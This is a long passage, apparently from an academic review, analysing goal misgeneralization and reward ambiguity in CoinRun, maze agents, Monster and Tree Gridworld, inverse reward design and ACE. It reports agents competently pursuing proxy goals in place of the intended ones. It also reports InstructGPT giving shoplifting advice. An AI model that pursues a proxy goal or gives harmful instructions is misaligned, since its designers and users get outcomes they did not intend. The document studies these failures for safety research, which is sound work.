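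Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the harmless part of this ambiguity from the rest. An agent that receives rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves exactly like one that receives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In general, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same number to each of them doesn't change which policies are best in any environment, just as it doesn't matter whether a wage is in dollars or cents. They call this *representational unidentifiability*. No experiment can remove it, and none needs to. (The result assumes that the agent goes on acting forever. If episodes can end early, a bonus for every step gives the agent a reason to delay the end.)

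*Experimental unidentifiability*, the harmful kind, occurs when two reward functions explain the behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y on the way is rewarding too, but less so. The agent's behaviour in this maze fits both explanations. An experimenter can move the walls and find out that y is rewarding, and that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4.

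If the experimenter can decide where every action leads, a few environments are enough. Amin and Singh's method first finds the best state by having the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, which halves the candidates in each round. It finds the worst state the same way. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjusting α until the agent is indifferent reveals the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, the method needs about 10 rounds to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 for the gambles.

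Amin and Singh concede that nobody has that much control over a real environment, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. Even the best of many reward estimates based on a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. They prove that repeatedly choosing the maze guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions is nearly optimal for an experimenter with such limited options. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity.

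In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) connect this theory to agents that learn from rewards, such as their CoinRun agent, which runs to the end of the level instead of to the coin. They argue that goal misgeneralization can arise from experimental unidentifiability, when the situations that distinguish the intended task from the proxy occur only after training.

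The analogy isn't perfect, because a program that does inverse reinforcement learning sees behaviour and has to work out the rewards, whereas an ordinary agent sees rewards and has to work out the behaviour. A more general theory covers both. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write f(R) for the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) for whatever the user wants to compute from R, such as the best policy. The ambiguity in the data is harmless if

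f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In other words, any two reward functions that the data can't distinguish must lead to the same result.

The data most like those of an ordinary agent are whole episodes with their exact total rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited data of this kind leave two things open. One is *potential shaping*, which changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

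R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and Φ gives each state a value. The agent gains reward for moving to a state with a higher value and loses it for moving to one with a lower value. Over a whole episode these changes cancel out, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state. The agent can't influence that term, so the best policy stays the same and the ambiguity is harmless, even in a new environment.

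The data also don't determine the rewards for steps that no episode can reach. These rewards can take any value without affecting the best policy, as long as the environment stays the same. In the corridor, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" differ only in such steps, because the agent can't touch a coin on square 5 if no episode puts one there. When the designers move the coin, the agent can reach some of these steps, so the difference between the two rewards can affect which policy is best.

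Learners that see only behaviour face a further ambiguity. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor tries to move forward and ends up on square A half the time and square B the other half. A reward of 1 on each square gives the same average as 2 on A and 0 on B, so a learner can't tell from the robot's behaviour which is right. On a dry floor, where the same action always leads to B, the first reward function gives 1 and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the effects of some actions change, a reward function inferred from behaviour may assign any average reward to those actions. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself.

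Skalse and colleagues show that combining different kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each kind rules out some reward functions that the others don't. But in a fixed environment most kinds of data are ambiguous in similar ways, so they too suggest using several environments.

### The function and the training situations

A reward can be ambiguous because of the reward function or because of the training situations. Suppose the can robot from earlier earns +1 for each can, but its owners also want it to leave their vases intact. This function gives "collect cans" and "collect cans without breaking anything" the same score in every building. Adding buildings full of vases won't help, because the reward doesn't depend on whether vases break, so the owners have to change the function. In the corridor example, the function is already correct, and the designers have to change the levels.

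Shah and colleagues describe the difference using three objectives: the one the designers have in mind, the one they use for training, and the one that best describes the system's behaviour. With the vases, the training objective doesn't match what the designers have in mind. In the corridor it does, but the system's behaviour may not match the training objective.

It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training contained few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended task did. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first and might have preferred the harmful answer, in which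 case the feedback itself would have been wrong. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were noisy, with some raters in favour and others against.

More varied training can also fail to help if the true cause is hidden. Kirk and Krueger, in *Causal Confusion as an Argument Against the Scaling Hypothesis* (2022), imagine a model that predicts whether people will buy ice cream from whether they wear shorts, without seeing the weather. People in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it isn't. If it is sunny on 90% of the days when people wear shorts in one town, and on 10% of such days in another, people in shorts buy ice cream 83.5% of the time in the first town and 31.5% in the second. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns predicts 57.5% for each, which is wrong in both. Adding more towns changes the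 average the model predicts, but it still can't tell the towns apart unless the data include a label for the town.

A commenter on the essay objected that a neural network could infer the weather from other clues, such as sunscreen purchases. The reply was that without labels or interventions, there is no way to tell which hidden variable is the right one. The objection is partly right when the clues are good. But the argument concerns models that learn to predict from fixed data. The agent in the corridor can see the coin, so a few well-chosen levels are enough to tell the possible tasks apart.

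An agent can learn the wrong task even when its training contains the information that distinguishes it from the right one. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid game called Monster Gridworld. An apple is worth +1 and a collision with a monster −1. Shields give no reward, but when a monster hits an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

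The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. It kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and it ended up with fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training had rewarded it for collecting apples but never for collecting shields, so an ideal observer could have worked out that shields had no value of their own. But an agent that valued shields for their own sake lost little reward while monsters were present, and this was enough for it to learn the wrong preference. Another agent, trained on 100-step episodes, had some training without monsters and behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

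A proxy task therefore only has to earn nearly as much reward as the intended task in the situations that training covers. The strict definition of an underspecified reward, which requires both tasks to score identically in all training situations, fits the corridor but is too narrow for Monster Gridworld.

### Is goal misgeneralization always causal confusion?

The thesis calls goal misgeneralization a direct consequence of causal confusion. It suggests that an agent learns the wrong goal when a spurious feature is easier to learn than the true cause. If this is right, any method that prevents causal confusion should also prevent goal misgeneralization.

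The thesis cites Kirk and Krueger in support, but their claim is weaker. They argue that a causally confused model may become incompetent in new situations or may competently pursue the wrong goal. If they are right, causal confusion can lead to goal misgeneralization, but it may not be the only cause.

The formal definitions of goal misgeneralization don't settle the matter, because they describe only behaviour and don't mention causes or spurious features. Langosco and colleagues say that a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment, but its actions there are more probable if it is maximizing some reward function than if it is following a rule without a goal. Shah and colleagues also require that the system could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little more training.

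Many examples do fit the thesis. In one that Shah and colleagues describe, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. A partner bot often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It was penalized repeatedly and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its past rewards. The partner's route had accompanied success in training without causing it, so this is causal confusion as well as goal misgeneralization.

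Another of their examples, Tree Gridworld, is harder to explain as causal confusion. An agent earns rewards by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left standing. The agent learns continually and its world never resets. At first it was so clumsy that any improvement in its chopping brought more reward, so "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both called for the same improvements. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to hold back. Chopping really does cause reward, so the agent wasn't relying on a spurious feature. It had learned that chopping faster brings more reward, which was true while trees were plentiful, and it kept acting on this after they became scarce.

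In a third case, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking for the values of the two unknowns. When the expression was 6 + 2, the model asked what 6 was. Every example had a question before the answer, so the rule "ask at least one question" fitted all ten. Whether the question counts as a spurious feature is a matter of interpretation, because the number of unknowns never varied in the examples, and by the usual definition something that never varies can't correlate with anything.

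The thesis's claim is therefore too strong unless "causal confusion" covers every kind of mistaken generalization, in which case the term explains little. Causal confusion is a common cause of goal misgeneralization, but not the only one. The distinction affects which fixes work. Hiding or changing inputs, as de Haan and colleagues did, can help an agent that relies on the wrong feature. It wouldn't have helped the woodcutter, which had no misleading input to hide and needed experience with a depleted forest.

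In each case, doing some other task earned about as much reward in training as doing the intended one. As Shah and colleagues point out, this shows only that goal misgeneralization is possible. Which task the system learns depends on its inductive bias and on chance, such as a network's random initial weights.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

If a reward fits several tasks, an agent could consider all of them instead of settling on one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to do this. In its example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the robot to meet grass and dirt, and prefers it to stay off the grass, but she doesn't think of lava. A robot that takes her function literally may drive straight into lava, because the function doesn't penalize it.

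Inverse reward design treats Alice's function as evidence about what she wants, rather than as a definition of it. The central assumption is that she probably chose a function that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. The functions here are weighted sums. Write φ for the number of squares of each terrain that the robot crosses, w for the true weights on those terrains, and w̃ for the weights Alice stated. Then

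P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

where φ̃ is the average of φ when the robot follows the stated weights in the training environment, and β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the robot's belief before it saw Alice's function, and Z(w) adds up exp(β w · φ̃) for all the functions she might have stated.

Suppose the robot crosses eight squares of dirt and one of grass in training. Then w · φ̃ is 8 times the weight on dirt plus the weight on grass, plus whatever the target is worth. The weight on lava doesn't appear because there was no lava to cross, so Alice's function doesn't change the robot's belief about lava. By contrast, a robot that takes the function literally treats the missing penalty as proof that lava is safe.

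The robot still needs a way to act under this uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weights from the robot's beliefs and choose the path that does best under the worst of them. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10 under those beliefs, the robot goes around it. If the robot used the average instead, it would drive through, because the average is 0.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested this in simulated grids. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps had lava on 5% of their squares. In one version, two sensors agreed about every type of terrain in training, but some test squares gave a target reading on one sensor and a grass reading on the other. This resembles the corridor, with the two sensors in place of the coin and the wall. A robot that took the reward literally went to the misleading squares when its reward function relied on the wrong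 sensor. A robot using inverse reward design went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. Alice's function came from a regression on samples of grass, dirt and target. Inverse reward design still kept the robot off the lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as one of the three familiar terrains. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The robot using inverse reward design reasoned from training paths planned on the classifier's labels, which aren't a weighted sum of the 50 numbers. This made its task harder, because it had to find weights that matched those paths as well as work out how uncertain the weights were.

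By the same reasoning, when the coin is on square 5 of the corridor, an agent that considers all four tasks possible can satisfy them all by picking up the coin and walking on to the wall. If it has time to do only one of these, every choice earns nothing in the worst case, so it has good reason to ask the designers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to how people understand each other. "Some of the apples are red" usually implies that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The listener infers this by considering what else the speaker could have said. The robot interprets Alice's reward function in the same way, by considering which others she could have written. This makes the comparison between rewards and language more useful than the entropy argument does, because it shows how a listener can deal with an ambiguous message.

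The method has several limits. It assumes that the true reward is close to some weighted sum of the features the robot can measure. A cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as an unexpected pot of gold. To work out its beliefs, the robot has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which is slow in complex environments. The choice of the worst case also depends on where zero reward is set, and there is no natural place to set it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares two forms of caution: planning for the worst of 100 sampled reward functions, and subtracting a penalty for states whose reward is uncertain.

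Caution also has a drawback when the designers' reward function is correct. In the corridor, the function rewards only the coin, so an agent that optimised it as written would go to the coin wherever it was. Inverse reward design would make the agent uncertain about the function, because one that rewarded reaching the wall would have produced the same behaviour in training. The method is better suited to a reward function that doesn't match the designers' wishes than to a correct one from which the agent has learned the wrong goal.

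Shah and colleagues suggest a related remedy for goal misgeneralization: train many models that all fit the data and consult a person when they disagree. A system that acts only when all the models agree may rarely act, while the result of averaging them depends on how much weight each one gets at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect that asking the designer questions will be essential. In the corridor, it would be enough to ask whether reaching the wall without the coin counts as success.

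## CoinRun: an agent that runs to the end of the level instead of to the coin

The corridor with the coin is a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game that OpenAI made to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past pits, saws and monsters to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the obstacles differ each time, but the coin is always at the far right, beside the end wall.

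Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, with only the pixels on the screen as input. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could still reach. The agent kept avoiding obstacles and monsters but generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level.

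Langosco and colleagues first called this an "objective robustness failure" and switched to "goal misgeneralization" in the 2022 version of the paper. For comparison, they also altered the contrast of the images the agent received. That made the agent incompetent, whereas moving the coin left it competent but running to the wrong place.

An agent that runs right will touch some coins on the way, so a moderate score doesn't show that it was aiming for them. Shah and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, tested this by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin, so it had probably been hitting the visible coins by accident too. They used a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, which the original agent lacked, and averaged the results over ten training runs. They used about 100 million training levels, a thousand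 times as many as the original experiment, but the extra levels didn't help because the coin was at the right end in every one.

### Moving some of the training coins

Koch and colleagues also trained agents on levels where the coin was in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. They tested each agent with every coin moved. The more often the coin had been moved in training, the less often the agent skipped it and ran to the end. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), a blog post by jbkjr and Langosco, presented the results. A commenter, adamShimi, read the graph as showing that moving the coin even 2% of the time cut these failures to about a third.

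The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often once some of the training coins had been moved. One guess, which the experiment doesn't test, was that these agents had learned that running right wasn't enough but weren't yet skilled enough to do anything better.

It is surprising that moving the coin in 2% of levels had such a large effect. If an agent that ignores coins still runs into half of the moved ones, it loses only about 1% of its reward. In Monster Gridworld, a small loss of reward like this wasn't enough to correct the agent. CoinRun may differ because a well-trained agent already gets nearly every coin at the end of a level. The moved coins then make up much of the reward it can still gain, so further training concentrates on them.

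In another variation, Shah and colleagues placed the coin 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along each level, with equal probability. An agent trained on these levels also collected coins placed anywhere else, although it had never seen a coin in the first four-fifths of a level.

These levels didn't rule out every proxy task. An agent that went to the coin if it was in the last fifth of the level, and otherwise ran to the end, would have earned full reward in all of them. The trained agent learned to go to the coin wherever it was, so its inductive bias happened to favour the intended task over this more complicated one, although inductive bias had favoured the wrong task when the coin was always at the end.

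Either remedy requires the designers to realize that the coin's position might change. They also need enough levels where it does. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) looks at training methods that favour such levels when they are very rare.

### The critic prefers the wall and the actor runs through it

Koch and colleagues suspected that the agent learned to run right, rather than to seek the coin, because running right is a simple rule for choosing actions. The same paper describes agents that misgeneralized in mazes and one that collected more keys than it could use. The 2022 version adds a closer analysis of what the CoinRun network had learned.

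The network has two outputs. The *actor* is the policy, which chooses the next action, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come from the current state. During training, these estimates help show whether an action was better or worse than expected. The actor doesn't use them to choose actions, so its choices can conflict with them.

To find out what the critic responds to, Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped the pixels that most affected the estimate, and these maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The maps are weaker evidence because it is often unclear whether a highlighted object raises or lowers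 the estimate.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that maximized this estimate would have stopped at the wall or come back to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time.

In the corridor, "reach the wall" and "keep right" were different tasks that earned the same reward as "reach the coin". The critic had learned something like "reach the wall", and the actor something like "keep right". Langosco and colleagues call the actor's behaviour "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" and point out that an actor might therefore misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the correct values.

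The way the critic and actor were trained makes their mismatch less surprising. The critic only predicts reward, and during training it was right to predict a reward near the wall. Training gave the actor no incentive to stop there, because the coin ended the level before stopping could matter. Neither was trained on what lies beyond the wall, so nothing made the critic's predictions there consistent with the actor's behavior.

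### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

If the actor merely keeps right, it isn't obvious that it has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in a way that tries to settle such questions, using a method called *agents and devices*. An agent, in this sense, tries to maximize some reward function. A device follows a fixed rule from observations to actions. For a recorded path τ, the method works out how probable the path is under each description:

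p_agent(τ) = Σ η(R) p(τ | R), summed over reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ η(d) p(τ | d), summed over devices d

The weights η measure how plausible each reward function or device was before anyone saw the path. Both sums allow for occasional random actions. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger than p_device there.

The researchers checked the formula on a 20-by-20 grid. Any accessible square could be a goal, and a device could base its action only on the kind of square it faced. In the table, smaller numbers in the middle columns mean that the path is more probable.

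| Behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random after its starting point has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula correctly classifies the second case as a goal-directed failure and the third as incompetence. However, the researchers wrote these paths by hand to imitate each kind of behaviour, rather than taking them from trained networks. The test therefore shows only that the formula can tell clear cases apart on a small grid.

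They acknowledge that in larger environments it is hard to choose sensible weights for the reward functions, and that the calculation soon becomes impossible. They didn't apply it to CoinRun, where the result might depend on which devices the calculation includes. The device "press right, and jump if something is in the way" describes much of what the CoinRun agent does. If the calculation included only cruder devices, the agent would look more as if it had a goal.

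Shah and colleagues object that this definition doesn't ask whether the policy could have done the intended task in the new environment. A policy that couldn't has lost an ability, they argue, whatever else it is doing. Their own definition has three conditions, all of which apply to the new setting:

- The system is capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra training or prompting would get it to do the task well.
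- Its actual behaviour doesn't accomplish the intended task.
- Its behaviour does accomplish some other task.

This definition applies to any learning system, including a language model, and using it doesn't require access to the weights. But it doesn't specify how much extra training counts as a little, and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. A system's behaviour may also fit several other tasks. For example, "reach the wall" and "keep right" described the CoinRun agent equally well until somebody made the wall permeable.

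### ACE: working out the alternatives from new levels

Designers can vary the coin's position in training only if they know it may change later. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) instead let the agent look at the new levels and work out what the training rewards might have been for. They call their method ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation).

The agent first trains on ordinary levels and records which situations brought a reward. It then explores 50 levels with moved coins, where it receives no rewards. It mostly runs right, and it saves the images from the first 50 time steps. ACE compares these images with the recorded situations and produces two candidate reward functions. In this experiment, one corresponded to reaching the right end of the level and the other to getting the coin.

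A "prudent" version of the agent maximizes the average of the two candidate rewards. The other version shows a person a high-scoring image for each candidate, and the person picks the image that shows success. The agent then trains for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues tested four agents on 50,000 levels with moved coins.

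| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline that picks at random among rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent, trained with the coin at the end | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person's choice | 71.70% |

The paper describes the last result as a more than fourfold improvement, because ACE beat the baseline by 16.2 percentage points and the standard agent beat it by 3.6. ACE collected about 21% more coins than the standard agent and still missed more than a quarter of them. The test covered so many levels that a lucky selection can't explain the difference. But the paper gives a single score for each agent and doesn't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

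Recordings of individual levels suggest that the ACE agent was aiming for the coin. In one level, both agents jumped over it. The standard agent then kept jumping against the end wall, while the ACE agent turned back and picked up the coin.

According to the paper, ACE uses no new reward information in the new levels. This is true of the step that produces the candidates and of the prudent agent, which achieved half of the improvement over the standard agent. But the better-performing version relies on a person's choice, which provides one bit of information about the reward.

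The harder part is producing a short list that contains the intended task. The 2023 paper doesn't explain how ACE does this and calls the algorithm proprietary. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for *classifiers*, networks that assign labels to images or texts.

In the simplest case, two classifiers learn from the same labelled examples, on which the intended rule and the spurious one always agree. They also receive unlabelled examples from the new setting. The program finds the new examples on which the two classifiers already differ most and trains them to differ more confidently there, by minimizing

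(1/k) Σ_A [ℓ(0 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(1 | x, θ₂)] + (1/k) Σ_B [ℓ(1 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(0 | x, θ₂)]

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two classifiers, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as a classifier assigns less probability to the stated label. A contains the k examples most likely to get label 0 from the first classifier and 1 from the second, and B contains the k most likely to get the opposite labels. The classifiers may agree on all other new examples. With images from CoinRun, one classifier might label an end wall with no coin as success and a coin in the middle of a level as failure, and the other might do the reverse.

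The user has to decide what share of the new examples the classifiers should disagree on. Daniels and colleagues tested two settings on six sets of images and texts. The setting that assumed disagreement on at least 10% of examples outperformed rival methods when the true share was 10%, but it lost accuracy as the share rose. The setting that assumed at least 50% did best when the true share was 50% or more, and poorly when it was lower. Daniels and colleagues also warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant. In CoinRun, that could be the colour of the background, and then neither candidate would be the intended task.

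ACE's developers have a commercial interest in its success. Armstrong is a co-founder of Aligned AI, the Oxford company that developed ACE and paid for part of the 2025 study. Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Aligned AI had just raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million and had a patent pending. Kahn attributed the score of 59% to "the previous best AI software", but it came from the standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues had trained for comparison.

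No independent team appears to have tested ACE on CoinRun, and the main experiments in the 2025 paper are all on classifiers. The closest outside evidence is *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), which studied the wider family of methods that look for several rules that fit the same data. It found that their success depends heavily on the network's design and earlier training. The CoinRun result is promising, but it comes from one experiment by the company that sells the method.

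Shah and colleagues' definition requires that agents trained on ordinary levels be able to fetch moved coins and need only a little training to start doing so. The experiment does suggest that they meet this requirement, because the ACE agent's extra training raised its score considerably and was only one two-thousandth as long as the standard agent's whole training.

### Does "causal confusion" fit?

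Moving the coin while the wall stays in place is an intervention, and it shows that the agent doesn't respond to what causes the reward. The term "causal confusion" describes the critic fairly well, because being near the end wall accompanied reward in every successful training episode without causing it, and the critic kept predicting reward there when the coin was no longer there.

The term fits the actor less well. The actor runs right and doesn't seem to use anything on the screen as a sign of success, since the agent ran through the wall as readily as past the coin. Running right also did lead to reward in training, as chopping trees did for the woodcutter.

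In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs that the agent hasn't noticed the coin, although "confusion" may suggest that it has noticed both the coin and the wall and picked the wrong one. They let a standard CoinRun agent hand control to an expert, an agent trained with moved coins, whenever it was unsure what to do. This improved its score, but it asked for help mostly at the end wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in mid-level. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when unsure.

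To see whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. One received the screen image as input. It gave the expert control in 11.4% of time steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the signals in a late layer of the standard agent's network. It gave the expert control less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network may not represent the coin at all.

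That conclusion may be too strong, because a program can fail to use information available to it. Earlier layers might also register the coin without passing it on. jbkjr and Langosco examined another CoinRun agent and found several internal features that responded to moved coins, but these also responded to saws or coloured ground. They called the results inconclusive. Jacob Hilton, who had helped develop the tools they used, pointed out in a comment that this agent had been trained on a slightly different version of the game from the one used in the test.

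Whether or not the network detects the coin, the rewards didn't train the actor to treat it differently from the rest of the scenery. Blanking out misleading inputs, as de Haan and colleagues did for imitation learners, might stop the critic from relying on the wall, but the actor would probably still run right, because that habit doesn't seem to depend on seeing the wall. Moving the coin in some training levels would change the actor's behavior directly, since an agent that keeps running past the coin loses reward.

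## Maze agents: which of the fitting tasks gets learned

A reward that fits several tasks doesn't determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn whichever task is easiest, either because that task depends on simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often. Mazes are convenient for studying this because researchers can vary the goal's position, colour and shape separately.

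### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, always placing the cheese in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner, much as the CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level.

They then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region in that corner, varying the region's width from 1 square to 16. Simply going to the corner no longer earned full reward once the region was wider than one square. Agents trained with wider regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large. By contrast, Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level after training on levels where the coin's position varied only within the last fifth.

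In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the agent whose region was 5 squares wide in about 5,200 mazes. In each maze, the cheese lay outside the region, and the path to the cheese split off from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so the same network went for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others.

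The layout of the maze partly determined whether the agent went to the cheese or the corner. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was less likely to fetch cheese that was far from the corner or far from the fork in the path. Both the walking distance and the straight-line distance from the fork seemed to matter, though straight-line distance is of little use in a maze full of walls. The agent had therefore learned a mixture of the two tasks, giving the cheese more weight when it was near.

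About halfway through this network, 11 of 128 channels also respond to the cheese's location. Each channel is a grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues could often send the mouse to a part of the maze by raising the single matching number in one of these channels. Trinh and colleagues found that the CoinRun network may not represent the coin at all. The difference is likely because an agent must detect the cheese to find it efficiently in a 5-by-5 region, but doesn't need to detect a goal that never moves. The agents trained with cheese in regions 1 and 2 squares wide never went after cheese outside the corner area.

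### Simple policies come first

The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) conjectures that "go to the corner" is easier to learn than "find the cheese" because simpler goals leave more of the network's parameters free. In a space with three parameters, a goal that fixes one leaves a surface of solutions, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, and training is more likely to reach the surface. A commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things might matter more than the number of solutions.

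Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, developed the first idea into a theory and tested it on a simpler version of the cheese task, an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. In some training episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. In a typical run, with the cheese placed at random in 60% of episodes, the agent went through three stages:

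- It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
- It headed for the top left corner, but passed through the cheese if that was on the way.
- It went straight to the cheese.

The agent changed stages abruptly and hardly improved for long periods between these changes. If training had stopped during the second stage, the agent would have behaved like the mouse that runs to the corner. Some agents skipped this stage, depending partly on how heavily the reward favoured short paths.

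The theory describes an idealized learner that considers all possible settings of the network's parameters and gives more weight to those that do well. After n episodes, it favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of

n G + λ log n

Here G is the policy's average *regret*, the gap between the best achievable reward and what the policy earns. The number λ measures complexity, in the sense of how precisely the parameters have to be set for the policy to work. The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple policy with some regret can win early on and lose later. The learner switches to the more complex policy when

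n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in G)

Suppose the complex policy's λ is higher by 200. If its regret is lower by 0.05, the switch happens after about 43,000 episodes. If levels that separate the two tasks are ten times rarer, the regret difference is only 0.005 and the switch happens after about 530,000 episodes. If no level separates them, the difference is zero and the switch never happens.

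Elliott and colleagues estimated λ for 25 agents and got averages of 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, which is the order the theory predicts. However, nobody has shown that ordinary training behaves like the idealized learner. The result also doesn't settle the argument with the commenter, because an agent that learns easy things first and stops once it has no more reward to gain would go through the same stages.

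### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues also suggested that agents tend to learn proxies they achieve more often than the intended task. They illustrated this with a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward, while picking up a key earns nothing. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

With 3 keys and 6 chests, the agent can open only three chests, so every key is worth collecting, but with 6 keys and 3 chests, the last three keys are useless. The trained agent still made detours to pick up all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

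"Collect keys" was an imperfect proxy even in training, because an agent that never opened a chest would have earned nothing. But opening a chest requires a key, so an agent that is still learning picks up keys at least as often as it opens chests. Holding a key also made a reward more likely, so the critic's value estimate probably came to rise after each key, which would have reinforced the actions that led there. Langosco and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Keys do help to cause reward, so the agent, like the woodcutter in Tree Gridworld, wasn't relying on a spurious feature. It had learned to value keys in a setting where they were scarce.

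### The yellow gem and the red line

In a third maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, so the agent couldn't rely on the line's position. They then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. "Get yellow things" and "get lines" had earned the same reward in training, so it was unclear which the agent would pursue. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 mazes, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

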